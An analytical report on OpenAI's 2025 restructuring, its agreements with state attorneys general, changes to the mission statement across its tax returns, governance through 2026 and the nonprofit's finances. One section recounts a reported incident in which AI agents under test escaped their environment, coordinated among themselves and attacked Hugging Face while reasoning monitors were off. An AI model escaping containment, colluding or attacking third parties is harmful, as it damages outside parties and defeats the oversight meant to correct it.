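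Obsolete rejected OpenAI's argument from May that competition had made the caps outdated. It replied that the caps only mattered if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors would not have fought to remove them unless they saw a real chance of that. Investors may simply have wanted ordinary shares they could sell, but Microsoft's new stake supports Obsolete's point. Fortune (2025) valued the stake at around $135 billion, and the California petitioners had put Microsoft's cap at about $92 billion. If the petitioners were right, Microsoft's shares were worth more on the first day than the most it could have earned under the old terms.

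Zvi also argued that OpenAI might have needed to offer new investors uncapped shares, but that this didn't explain why it should lift the cap for people who had already invested under one. OpenAI's best answer is that it had agreed to the change as a condition of raising money. SoftBank, for example, had just approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment.

### What OpenAI announced

Bret Taylor (2025), the board's chair, made the announcement in *Built to benefit everyone*. He wrote that the nonprofit remained in control and held equity worth about $130 billion, and that it would get more if the company reached a valuation milestone. He said the nonprofit would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning protection against AI's risks. He also wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" after talks with the two attorneys general, but he did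 not describe any of them.

Taylor left out many of the signed terms on how the nonprofit's control was supposed to work. He didn't mention the safety committee or its power to halt releases, the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, the one-year deadline for a second separate director, the notice periods or the meetings with state officials. OpenAI covers the committee, the overlapping boards and the deadline on its structure page. It also says there that the nonprofit can replace the company's directors at any time, but doesn't mention that shareholders can remove them too.

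Taylor's claim that the nonprofit "remains in control" is true of its power to choose directors, but it omits that the deal greatly reduced what the nonprofit controls. Before the deal, the nonprofit could in principle direct any decision. Afterwards, it could choose the company's directors, veto a short list of changes and overrule the company on safety.

California's MOU, in turn, gives no figure for the nonprofit's stake and no warrant terms, and it does not mention the $25 billion. One of its closing paragraphs states that it contains all the terms the parties agreed on, so Bonta could not sue under the MOU merely because the nonprofit spent less than $25 billion. He could still act if the nonprofit neglected its charitable purpose. Taylor gave no timetable for the spending.

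Neither the MOU nor Taylor's post addresses who controls AGI. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's license had excluded them. Under a new agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel confirms OpenAI has built.

### Was it a good deal for the public?

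How good the agreements look depends largely on what they are compared with. They were clearly better than the December 2024 plan, and Not for Private Gain called them "a substantial improvement" on it in its November 2025 statement. The nonprofit kept a say over safety, and its stake was worth more than four times the $30 billion reported in January, though much of the increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation.

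The deal looks worse when compared with the structure OpenAI actually had. The coalition still considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission, and described the nonprofit's loss of AGI as "poignant". Whitmer asked how the nonprofit could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company it doesn't control. His host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the answer depends on how AGI arrives. The loss is very serious if AGI comes suddenly and gives its owner enormous power, but if it spreads gradually through ordinary products, the nonprofit may never have had a chance to step in and share the benefits.

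A listener to the same podcast made a good case for the deal, arguing that the nonprofit used to have full control on paper but none in practice, and that its new powers are narrower but more likely to be used because two attorneys general are now watching. Whitmer thought this was reasonable. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen agreed that the nonprofit had not exercised real control, but disagreed that this would change. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

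Even Zvi, the harshest critic of the financial terms, was "reasonably happy" with the terms on control and thought they would matter more than the money if they lasted. He doubted they would last, because a company always has an incentive to loosen supervision it doesn't want. The same people held nearly all the seats on both boards, so there was little to stop a gradual loosening from inside. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the directors' legal duty to the mission was a partial remedy, because it gives the attorneys general grounds to intervene.

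In Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely raised a more basic legal objection, that OpenAI should have had to prove the restructuring would advance its mission better than keeping its existing structure. Jennings's announcement doesn't address this objection, because it compares the final plan only with OpenAI's first proposal and not with the structure it replaced. She may have concluded that a lawsuit was too risky, because charities can generally sell assets for a fair price, or that a negotiated list of duties was better than winning in court to keep the old structure. Whitmer also suspected political pressure, since both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI was among the most valuable private companies in the world.

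Despite the two states' agreements with OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawyers were still asking a federal court to undo the company's turn toward profit. They argued that his donations had created a charitable trust that OpenAI was bound to honor. The MOU expressly has no effect on other litigation, so they were free to continue. According to Obsolete, the judge had made clear that she could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue. The case went to trial the following spring, and the jury found that he had sued too late, so the agreements stayed in place.

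## November 2025: the mission statement in nine tax returns

Exactly three weeks after the date on California's agreement, Sam Altman signed the nonprofit's tax return for 2024. In it, OpenAI cut its mission statement from 63 words to 13: "OpenAIs [sic] mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." In the previous return, OpenAI had described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but it removed both "safely" and the phrase about financial return from the new statement.

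Few people noticed the deletion until February 2026, when Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, pointed it out in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. He had found it while reading the return. The same month, in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the mission statements in all nine returns. He took the text from ProPublica's archive and used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to turn it into a revision history that shows each year's edits like tracked changes.

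### Six wordings

Form 990 has spaces for the mission on its summary page and in Part III, and OpenAI usually entered the same text in both. The table breaks that text into parts.

| Returns | Main aim | Safety | Money | Spread of benefits | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
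| 2018, 2019 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | **Removed** |
| 2020 | **"as a whole" removed** | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | – |
| 2021 | **"build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity"** | **"develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology"** | Unchanged | Unchanged | – |
| 2022, 2023 | **"safely" added before "benefits humanity"** | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | – |
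| 2024 | **"ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity"** | **Removed** | **Removed** | **Removed** | – |

The first version opens with a sentence from OpenAI's launch announcement of December 11, 2015. OpenAI (2015) also explained the phrase about money there, writing that its researchers could focus better on doing good if they were free from financial obligations.

OpenAI dropped the promise to share plans openly from its 2018 return. The year on the form is a poor guide to when OpenAI made the edit, because returns come out late. Siviq dates the signature on that return to November 15, 2019, eight months after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP. Five months later, OpenAI removed the open-source clause from its certificate of incorporation. Anyone who compared the returns when the 2018 one came out would have had an early hint of that change.

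The 2020 edits look like copyediting. OpenAI dropped "as a whole". It also changed "We think" to "OpenAI believes" but didn't change "want" later in the same sentence to agree with the new subject.

The 2021 edits were more substantial. OpenAI now had a "mission" instead of a "goal", and it planned to build and deploy the technology itself instead of helping the world do so. Willison noticed that the tone had also become more confident, with "most likely to benefit" humanity changed to "benefits". In the copy of the 2021 text on Intellispect, a site with data from charities' returns, OpenAI also refers to "the companys goal", an odd phrase for a charity. By then the for-profit ran the laboratory, so the writer was probably thinking of the whole enterprise.

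OpenAI added the word "safely" to its mission statement in the 2022 return, which it had until November 15, 2023 to file. It made no other significant change in that return and kept the same text in its 2023 return.

In the 2024 return, OpenAI also dropped its aim of spreading AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. That aim had been in all eight earlier returns and "safely" in only two, but the removal of "safely" got much more attention. The new phrase "all of humanity" still implies that everyone should gain something, but a very uneven division of the gains could satisfy it. Three weeks before Altman signed the return, the nonprofit had given up its right to all profits above the caps, which was OpenAI's main way to share an enormous success with the public.

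### Checking Fortune's claims

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) brought the story to a wider audience in Fortune. The article has a useful list of the wordings, but several of its claims don't match the returns.

The headline's count is off by one, because six wordings make five changes. Gioino also wrote that "safely", the word in the headline, was in every earlier return, but the article's own list shows that OpenAI used it in the mission statement only for 2022 and 2023. The word "safe" did appear in the mission statement in all eight earlier returns, so OpenAI did remove a long-standing reference to safety.

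Gioino also wrote that OpenAI had removed "all references to safety". That is true of the mission statement but not of the return as a whole. In describing its 2024 accomplishments, OpenAI wrote of "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity", which is almost exactly the old mission. It also reported grants for AI safety research and a training method that teaches models the text of safety rules. The description ends, as it did in the two previous returns, with the goal of "safe, effective, and productive" AI.

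The "safely benefits humanity" passage can't simply be text someone forgot to delete, because it introduces the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in May 2024. The drafter may have been working from the old mission statement, or OpenAI may have seen no conflict between the two versions. Either way, it would be strange for a company trying to drop its commitment to safety to restate it on the same form.

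Fortune's other major error concerns taxes. Gioino wrote that the 2024 return "marked the last time the company claimed tax-exempt status". In that return, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit was a section 501(c)(3) organization and had not dissolved or ceased operations. Those answers don't cover the period after the October 2025 recapitalization, but it changed the legal form of the for-profit and left the charity in place. ProPublica lists donations to the nonprofit as tax deductible. The mistake probably comes from treating "OpenAI" as a single organization that stopped being a charity.

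Both Gioino and Ebrahim also wrote that the nonprofit had given up about three-quarters of its control. They seem to have subtracted its 26 percent stake from 100, but ownership isn't the same as control. Before the deal the nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2 percent of the business but controlled all of it, and the deal raised its stake to 26 percent while reducing its control.

### A turn toward profit?

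Ebrahim thinks the edit explicitly signals that OpenAI is putting profit ahead of the safety of its products. He argues that because charities' tax returns are public, they have become a way for charities to tell the world their purpose. He connects the edit to the restructuring and to the investors behind it. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit business. Ebrahim also cites a report by the technology news outlet Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team, and he mentions lawsuits that blame the company's products for deaths.

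Neither Ebrahim nor Fortune mentions another change in the returns that supports this reading. In the 2022 return, OpenAI wrote that its related organizations were legally bound to pursue the mission, including by following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the 2023 return, it kept the part about pursuing the mission and deleted the rest. So OpenAI took safety and independence from profit out of its description of the for-profit a year before it took them out of the mission statement. Altman signed the 2023 return about six weeks before OpenAI announced its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

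The claim about profit incentives had never been credible, so deleting it made the return more accurate. The same is largely true of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That phrase suited a laboratory funded by donations, and it arguably remained true of the nonprofit, which has no investors. It was misleading about the wider enterprise once OpenAI LP began raising money, yet OpenAI repeated it in six returns filed after it announced that company. Its removal in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of when OpenAI turned toward profit, since the decisive step came in 2019.

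OpenAI disputes that making money conflicts with its mission. According to ABC News, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in October 2024 that the best way to accomplish the mission was to develop products, many of them free, that help people solve problems. She said commercial partnerships had helped too.

The removal of "safely" is harder to explain as a correction. A company can promise safety however it raises its money, so the restructuring had not made the word inaccurate.

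### Or one mission for every document?

The more innocent explanation is that OpenAI wanted the tax return to match its other documents. It had already used the 13-word mission in its 2018 Charter and written it into the nonprofit's certificate in April 2020. In October 2025, two agreements with regulators required the for-profit to have the same mission as the nonprofit. If OpenAI had repeated the old text in the return three weeks later, the public record would have shown two different missions for the charity. In Part III of the form, filers are also supposed to enter the mission their governing body adopted, so the certificate's wording was arguably the right one all along.

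The mismatch was already there in the 2018 return. Siviq's republished copy lists the Charter among the year's accomplishments but gives the older mission. In the mission field of its 2020 return, OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence", but further down the same page it described its mission as developing "Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity".

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI edited the mission statement in three returns after it amended the certificate, and none of those edits made the two match. The last one added "safely" to a sentence whose official version didn't have the word, so somebody must have thought it worth including. Second, matching the Charter required changing only the first sentence. A wish for consistency explains that change, but it doesn't fully explain why OpenAI removed the second sentence, about safe AI and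 widely shared benefits. The Charter itself follows the mission almost immediately with a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

The OpenAI explanation that Fortune printed concerns an earlier change. In the passage that Gioino quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had "rephrased our mission" and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The passage comes from OpenAI's December 2024 post on its structure and describes what OpenAI did in 2019, when it created the capped-profit company. OpenAI published the post almost eleven months before Altman signed the return, so it can't be a reply to criticism of the return. Neither Gioino nor Ebrahim quotes any comment from OpenAI on the edit in the return.

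The passage still supports the innocent explanation, because it dates the shorter mission to 2019. But OpenAI left the passage's reference to safety out of the return. In 2019 OpenAI had planned to achieve its mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and those words would have fitted easily on the form.

Bourgeois told the Associated Press in October 2024 that the mission had remained constant. By then, the nonprofit had used five different wordings in its returns. She was right about the most general idea, since OpenAI wrote in all nine returns that AI should benefit humanity. But it changed what it wrote about openness, who would build the technology, and how AI's benefits should be shared.

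Consistency was probably the main reason for the edit. Few people read tax forms, so a company would be unlikely to use one to announce a retreat from safety, and OpenAI still writes on its website that its mission requires "simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world". But the people who prepared and approved the return had room to keep a sentence about safety and didn't, which is some evidence about OpenAI's priorities, though much weaker than Ebrahim suggests.

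### The legal weight of the mission statement

Willison wrote that the mission statement on the return has "actual legal weight", because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. He is partly right, since the IRS can examine any charity's return, and a mission that described a private business would invite questions. But the exemption depends on whether the charity's founding document limits it to charitable purposes and whether it mainly pursues them in practice. Neither test requires a charity to promise safety, so deleting "safely" would not by itself put the exemption at risk.

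Other documents bind OpenAI much more firmly.

| Text | How OpenAI can change it | Who can enforce it | Does it mention safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation | The directors amend it and file the amendment in Delaware | Both attorneys general | Yes, as amended in 2020 |
| OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission | The nonprofit, large shareholders and, through their agreements, both states | Yes, in a rule for directors |
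| California's agreement | Both sides must consent in writing | California's attorney general | Yes, in several terms |
| The mission statement on Form 990 | OpenAI enters new words on the next return | Nobody directly | Not in the 2024 return |

Ebrahim argues that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions it. The 2020 version of the nonprofit's certificate weakens this argument, because it lists supporting efforts to "safely distribute" AI and its benefits as one of the charity's activities. An attorney general who thought OpenAI was releasing dangerous products could cite that clause, along with the specific safety terms in the October agreements. Ebrahim acknowledges those terms but doubts that directors who sit on both boards can oversee themselves.

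His argument is stronger when applied to the company's board. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, so its wording affects what they have to weigh. If the mission were to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", a critic of a risky release could cite the word "safely". With a mission that mentions only benefits, directors could defend the release by arguing that the product would help millions of people and that delaying it would deprive them of that help. A court might well reply that unsafe AI doesn't benefit humanity, but the directors would have a stronger case than if the mission included "safely".

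The official mission had already lacked the word for years, so the tax return didn't create this problem. The old wording would be useful mainly as evidence of how the nonprofit had recently understood its mission, and a lawyer can still cite it from the 2022 and 2023 returns.

Donors could also argue that they gave money in reliance on the old mission statements. That argument would be weak for the word "safely", because about 94 percent of the nonprofit's donations through 2024 had arrived by the end of 2019, before the word first appeared. It would be stronger for the phrase about financial return, which OpenAI used in its launch announcement and in every tax return for the years when most of the money came in. But a donor would still need the right to sue and would have to sue in time, and Elon Musk's case failed because he sued too late.

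Ebrahim also blames the attorneys general of California and Delaware for letting OpenAI abandon its mission of safety. He notes that California's Rob Bonta, in announcing the agreement, didn't indicate whether he knew that the reference to safety was gone. Bonta could not have read the 2024 return by then, because Altman hadn't signed it, but he had accepted the shorter mission in the agreement. He may have thought that specific duties, such as the safety committee's power to halt a release, were worth more than the word "safely", and for enforcement he would have been right.

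Ebrahim would rather rely on ownership than on wording. When the nonprofit health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, California regulators required it to transfer 80 percent of its equity to a health foundation, which gave the foundation majority control. A nonprofit institute owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, a newspaper that became a public benefit corporation in 2016. A majority stake would give OpenAI's nonprofit more money and stop other shareholders from removing its directors. It would do less to solve the problem Ebrahim identifies, because the nonprofit already appoints the whole company board and has filled it almost entirely with its own directors.

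The most important change to OpenAI's stated purpose came in April 2020, when the nonprofit amended its certificate. According to Siviq, OpenAI answered "No" on its 2020 return when asked about significant changes to its governing documents. That answer may be correct. OpenAI usually files in November, which suggests that it filed its 2019 return after the amendment, and in that case the amendment belonged on the 2019 return. But someone who compared only the mission statements would have missed the amendment and seen the removal of "as a whole" as the main change for 2020.

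## November 2025 to December 2026: state oversight and the first return after the restructuring

When OpenAI's recapitalization closed, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later he sued the company and the nonprofit together, alleging a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Little is public about how the agreements worked in between. The nonprofit's finances are clearer because it reported a value for its stake in OpenAI for the first time in its 2025 tax return.

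### Compliance with the agreements

The fullest public account of compliance comes from Not For Private Gain, an opponent of the deal, which assessed the agreements term by term in September 2026. Its main verdicts are below.

| Promise | What was public by September 2026 | The coalition's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings with both states | Neither the dates nor the subjects | Presumed compliant |
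| 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event that required notice | Presumed compliant |
| The nonprofit's approval of six kinds of decision | No sign that the company had skipped an approval | Presumed compliant |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Its chair testified to two formal requests for delay | Compliant |
| Directors weigh only the mission on safety | The rule is in the company's certificate, but OpenAI had serious safety failures | Potentially noncompliant |
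| Free staff and services for the nonprofit | The contract is secret, and no oversight staff are known | Potentially noncompliant |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Only Sam Altman is an employee, but most directors have business ties to OpenAI or its industry | Potentially noncompliant |
| Three company committees made up of independent directors | No list of members | Uncertain |
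| A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | None yet | To be determined |
| A yearly public report on the mission | None yet | To be determined |

"Presumed compliant" means only that the coalition knew of no breach. OpenAI's leaders may have attended all or none of their required meetings with the two states. Regulators often keep such talks confidential, so the lack of public information about them is weak evidence either way.

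The notice rule probably hadn't been triggered, since the company had not amended its certificate of incorporation or changed hands. A stock market listing could trigger it, and OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). If the listing involved new stock that can vote for directors, the nonprofit would have to approve it in writing. If it reduced the nonprofit's special voting rights, the states would also be entitled to notice.

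The company's first report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. The coalition wanted OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the safety committee had used its powers, and whether the committee would keep those powers after a stock market listing.

### Three new directors

In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Neither appointment fulfilled OpenAI's promise to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board.

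OpenAI filled that place on September 9 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work there. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the deal's first year, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it last-minute and the bare minimum. "Last-minute" is a little unfair, because the deadline was still seven weeks away. But OpenAI had disclosed its worst known safety failure seven weeks earlier, which may have influenced the timing more than the deadline did.

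Christiano was a new director, but California's text, read literally, called for an existing director to give up a company seat. Calling this a breach would be pedantic. He was also close to the kind of director Not for Private Gain favored, since his background in safety suits the nonprofit's remaining powers better than most of his colleagues' experience does.

The overlap between the two boards hardly changed. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, so directors with a duty to the company's shareholders could still outvote the other two on any matter. *OpenAI Report Card* had complained to Bonta in May 2026 that the structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". As of September, the nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own.

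### What the Musk trial revealed

The jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late, so the agreements stayed in place and the verdict did not settle whether the restructuring had been fair to the charity. The trial still mattered for oversight because OpenAI's directors testified under oath.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence so far that the nonprofit's control is not purely nominal. But the dates and reasons for the delays are unknown, and they may have come before the agreements, since the SSC already existed in 2024. A company also gives up much less by waiting for more data than by cancelling a release.

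Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, was asked in testimony whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the nonprofit wasn't designed to do research, but he left out its second job under the agreements, which is to supervise the company's safety decisions. His description fits the nonprofit's hiring so far, which has been for grants and general operations.

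The lawsuit also revealed business ties that the nonprofit's tax returns had never disclosed. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the California agreement OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman also held a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. In total, he held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

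The *Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The facts it lists don't prove this, because a deal with a director's company can be fair if the other directors know of the director's interest and approve the terms. But OpenAI hasn't published its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell what it required. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

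### The Hugging Face attack

The agreements faced their hardest test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- **May 12:** Agents working on separate tasks began exchanging messages on an improvised message board.
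- **June 27:** OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **July 4:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.
- **Mid-July:** About 700 agents took part in a weekend-long attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not known that its models were responsible.
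- **July 21:** OpenAI said publicly that they were.

OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

It is unclear whether any of this broke the agreements. The rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission applies to directors, but employees made the known decisions. OpenAI had not released these models, so the SSC's express power to halt releases did not cover the attack, and the part of its authority that did is the least clearly drafted. It is also not known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

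OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was also out of date. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, so it didn't mention the powers that the two states had since secured for the SSC. The policy calls for a review at least once a year, and in August 2026 OpenAI promised to update it.

### Two states investigate

In June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from several states about the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to Condon's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO looms*. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively". The states didn't identify themselves, so it is unclear whether Delaware or California was among them.

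After the Hugging Face attack, both of OpenAI's charity regulators acted publicly. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that Bonta had revealed serving an investigative subpoena on the company. Baker (2026) reported on November 2, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice, under Kathy Jennings, had also served one.

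Bonta then sued OpenAI, as Scripps News reported on November 17 in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations yet, but OpenAI's account of the attack supports some of them, including the missed warnings and the gap in monitoring.

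The complaint's cover cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business. These laws have practical advantages over a claim under the 2025 agreement. Only the nonprofit signed that agreement, it specifies no penalties, and its wording on safety is vague enough to be disputed for years. Under the unfair competition law, a judge can order the company itself to change its conduct and can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation.

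Bonta named the OpenAI Foundation as the first defendant and OpenAI Group PBC as the second, and he refers to the two together as "OpenAI". This suits an argument that the charity shares responsibility for what its company does. However, any penalty the charity paid would come out of assets that Bonta, as the regulator of charities, is supposed to protect for the public.

The complaint also offers some indirect evidence about those confidential meetings. Bonta writes that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. Under the agreement, OpenAI's leaders must give his office timely information about its operations. If his description is accurate, he still lacked the information he needed about the most serious safety failure OpenAI has disclosed, even after a year of regular access.

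### From $14.7 million to $167 billion

At the end of 2024, the nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million. At the end of 2025, its interests in OpenAI alone had a reported value of about $167 billion, more than 11,000 times as much. EconoTimes reported that this consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The increase came not from donations but from exchanging the nonprofit's earlier claims on the business for new ones that are much easier to price.

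| What the nonprofit held | Before the recapitalization | Value on the 2024 return | After the recapitalization | Value at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ownership | A small investment interest, reportedly about 2 percent in 2023 | None | 26 percent of the shares at closing | $140.2 billion |
| A claim on extreme success | All profits above the caps | None | A warrant for more shares | $26.8 billion |
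| Control | Management through a general partner | None | Class N shares, which elect the directors | No separate figure reported |

Investors buy and sell ordinary shares in OpenAI, so the shares can be valued at a recent price. Nobody had ever sold a right to the profits above the caps. Accounting rules widened the gap in recorded value, because the old claims could stay on the books at almost nothing, while a charity that swaps an asset for a substantially different one generally records the new one at its current value.

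The jump is therefore weak evidence that the charity gained from the deal, because its old claims were already valuable. At the $157 billion valuation investors used in October 2024, even a 2 percent interest would have been worth about $3 billion, or some 200 times the total assets on the charity's balance sheet that year. Its right to profits above the caps would have added to that. If that right was as valuable as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believed, the charity became poorer in the year its reported wealth rose so sharply.

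The nonprofit's control of the company still seems to have no separate valuation. The two reported amounts are for equity and rights to shares, although Public Citizen had argued that control was worth at least $30 billion. A buyer of the whole stake would presumably pay more if it included the power to appoint the company's board.

The $167 billion is $37 billion more than the $130 billion that OpenAI announced in October 2025, mostly because it includes the warrant, worth $26.8 billion, which the earlier figure left out. The shares themselves rose in value by $10.2 billion, or about 8 percent, in two months. If the nonprofit still held exactly 26 percent, the whole company would be worth about $539 billion, compared with $500 billion at closing. If new investors had diluted the stake by then, the implied value would be higher.

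### What the warrant might be worth

The nonprofit gets shares under the warrant only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years. That prospect is remote, but the warrant was worth $26.8 billion. Options with a long time to run can be very valuable when the share price swings a lot.

One can make a rough guess at the undisclosed number of shares by supposing that the warrant works like an ordinary option to buy shares in 2040 at ten times their 2025 price. The standard Black-Scholes formula, with interest rates at 4 percent, then gives these results:

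| Assumed yearly volatility of the share price | Value of the right to buy one share | Part of the company that $26.8 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 21 percent of today's share price | About 24 percent |
| 60 percent | 51 percent of today's share price | About 10 percent |

The real terms may be quite different, but on these assumptions the warrant covers a substantial part of the company. In both cases, the formula gives only about a 3 percent chance that the price rises tenfold. This probability is adjusted for risk, so it is lower than an ordinary forecast. Nearly all the warrant's value comes from the small chance that OpenAI becomes extremely successful, as was true of the profit rights that the nonprofit gave up.

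### A fortune on paper

By these figures, the nonprofit is the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, as the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) noted. Unlike those institutions, which have spread their money across many investments, the nonprofit holds most of its wealth as a stake in one unlisted company, whose value can change quickly. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. In December, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, at about $50 billion a year, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

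Critics in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition want the nonprofit to diversify in case the AI boom ends, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). To raise $25 billion at the year-end value, the nonprofit would have to sell about 18 percent of its holding, cutting its stake from 26 percent to about 21 percent. It would keep the Class N shares and the power to appoint directors, but it would have fewer votes to stop other shareholders from removing those directors.

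The nonprofit's stake also faces a political risk. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government 5 percent of their equity, but it hasn't made clear whether its own 5 percent would come from new stock or from existing owners. If the nonprofit alone supplied the shares, it would lose nearly a fifth of its holding, or about $27 billion at the value of the stake at the end of 2025.

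### Grants

The nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, more than five times the $7,610,333 that the OpenAI Foundation reported for 2024. The 2025 amount was still only about 0.02 percent of the value of the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI at the end of the year.

The percentage is accurate but unfair, because the nonprofit received its shares on October 28 and could hardly have sold some, hired staff and chosen recipients in the nine weeks left in the year. It gave away almost three times the $14.7 million it owned at the start of the year.

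Nearly all of the $41 million seems to have gone to one program. In December 2025, the nonprofit announced $40.5 million for 208 groups whose work includes job training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). If all of that counted as 2025 spending, only about half a million dollars was left for everything else. A year earlier, the nonprofit was funding university research on how to keep advanced AI under human control. So its spending on AI safety research probably fell sharply even as its total giving rose.

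Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the December grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organization with OpenAI's resources. Others feared that the nonprofit would use grants to quiet its critics. But PICO California, a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 with no special limits on its advocacy and said it would stay in the coalition. However, OpenAI had subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the same coalition, for their internal communications in its case against Musk. Robert Ross, who had advised OpenAI on its charitable plans, found the subpoenas "distressing".

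The sums grew quickly in 2026. In March the nonprofit made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Fortune (2026) reported that those joining included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who now leads the nonprofit's work on protection against AI's risks. By early December the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT Home. It therefore seems to be keeping its March promise, at least in the grants it has approved.

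The $25 billion pledge of October 2025 is harder to judge, because OpenAI gave no timetable and declined to provide one to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The commitments approved by December 2026 amount to 4 percent of the pledge. At $1 billion a year, committing the rest would take until about 2050. That would be an odd pace for a charity whose leaders expect AI to transform the world within a few years, though new grantmakers usually start slowly and speed up.

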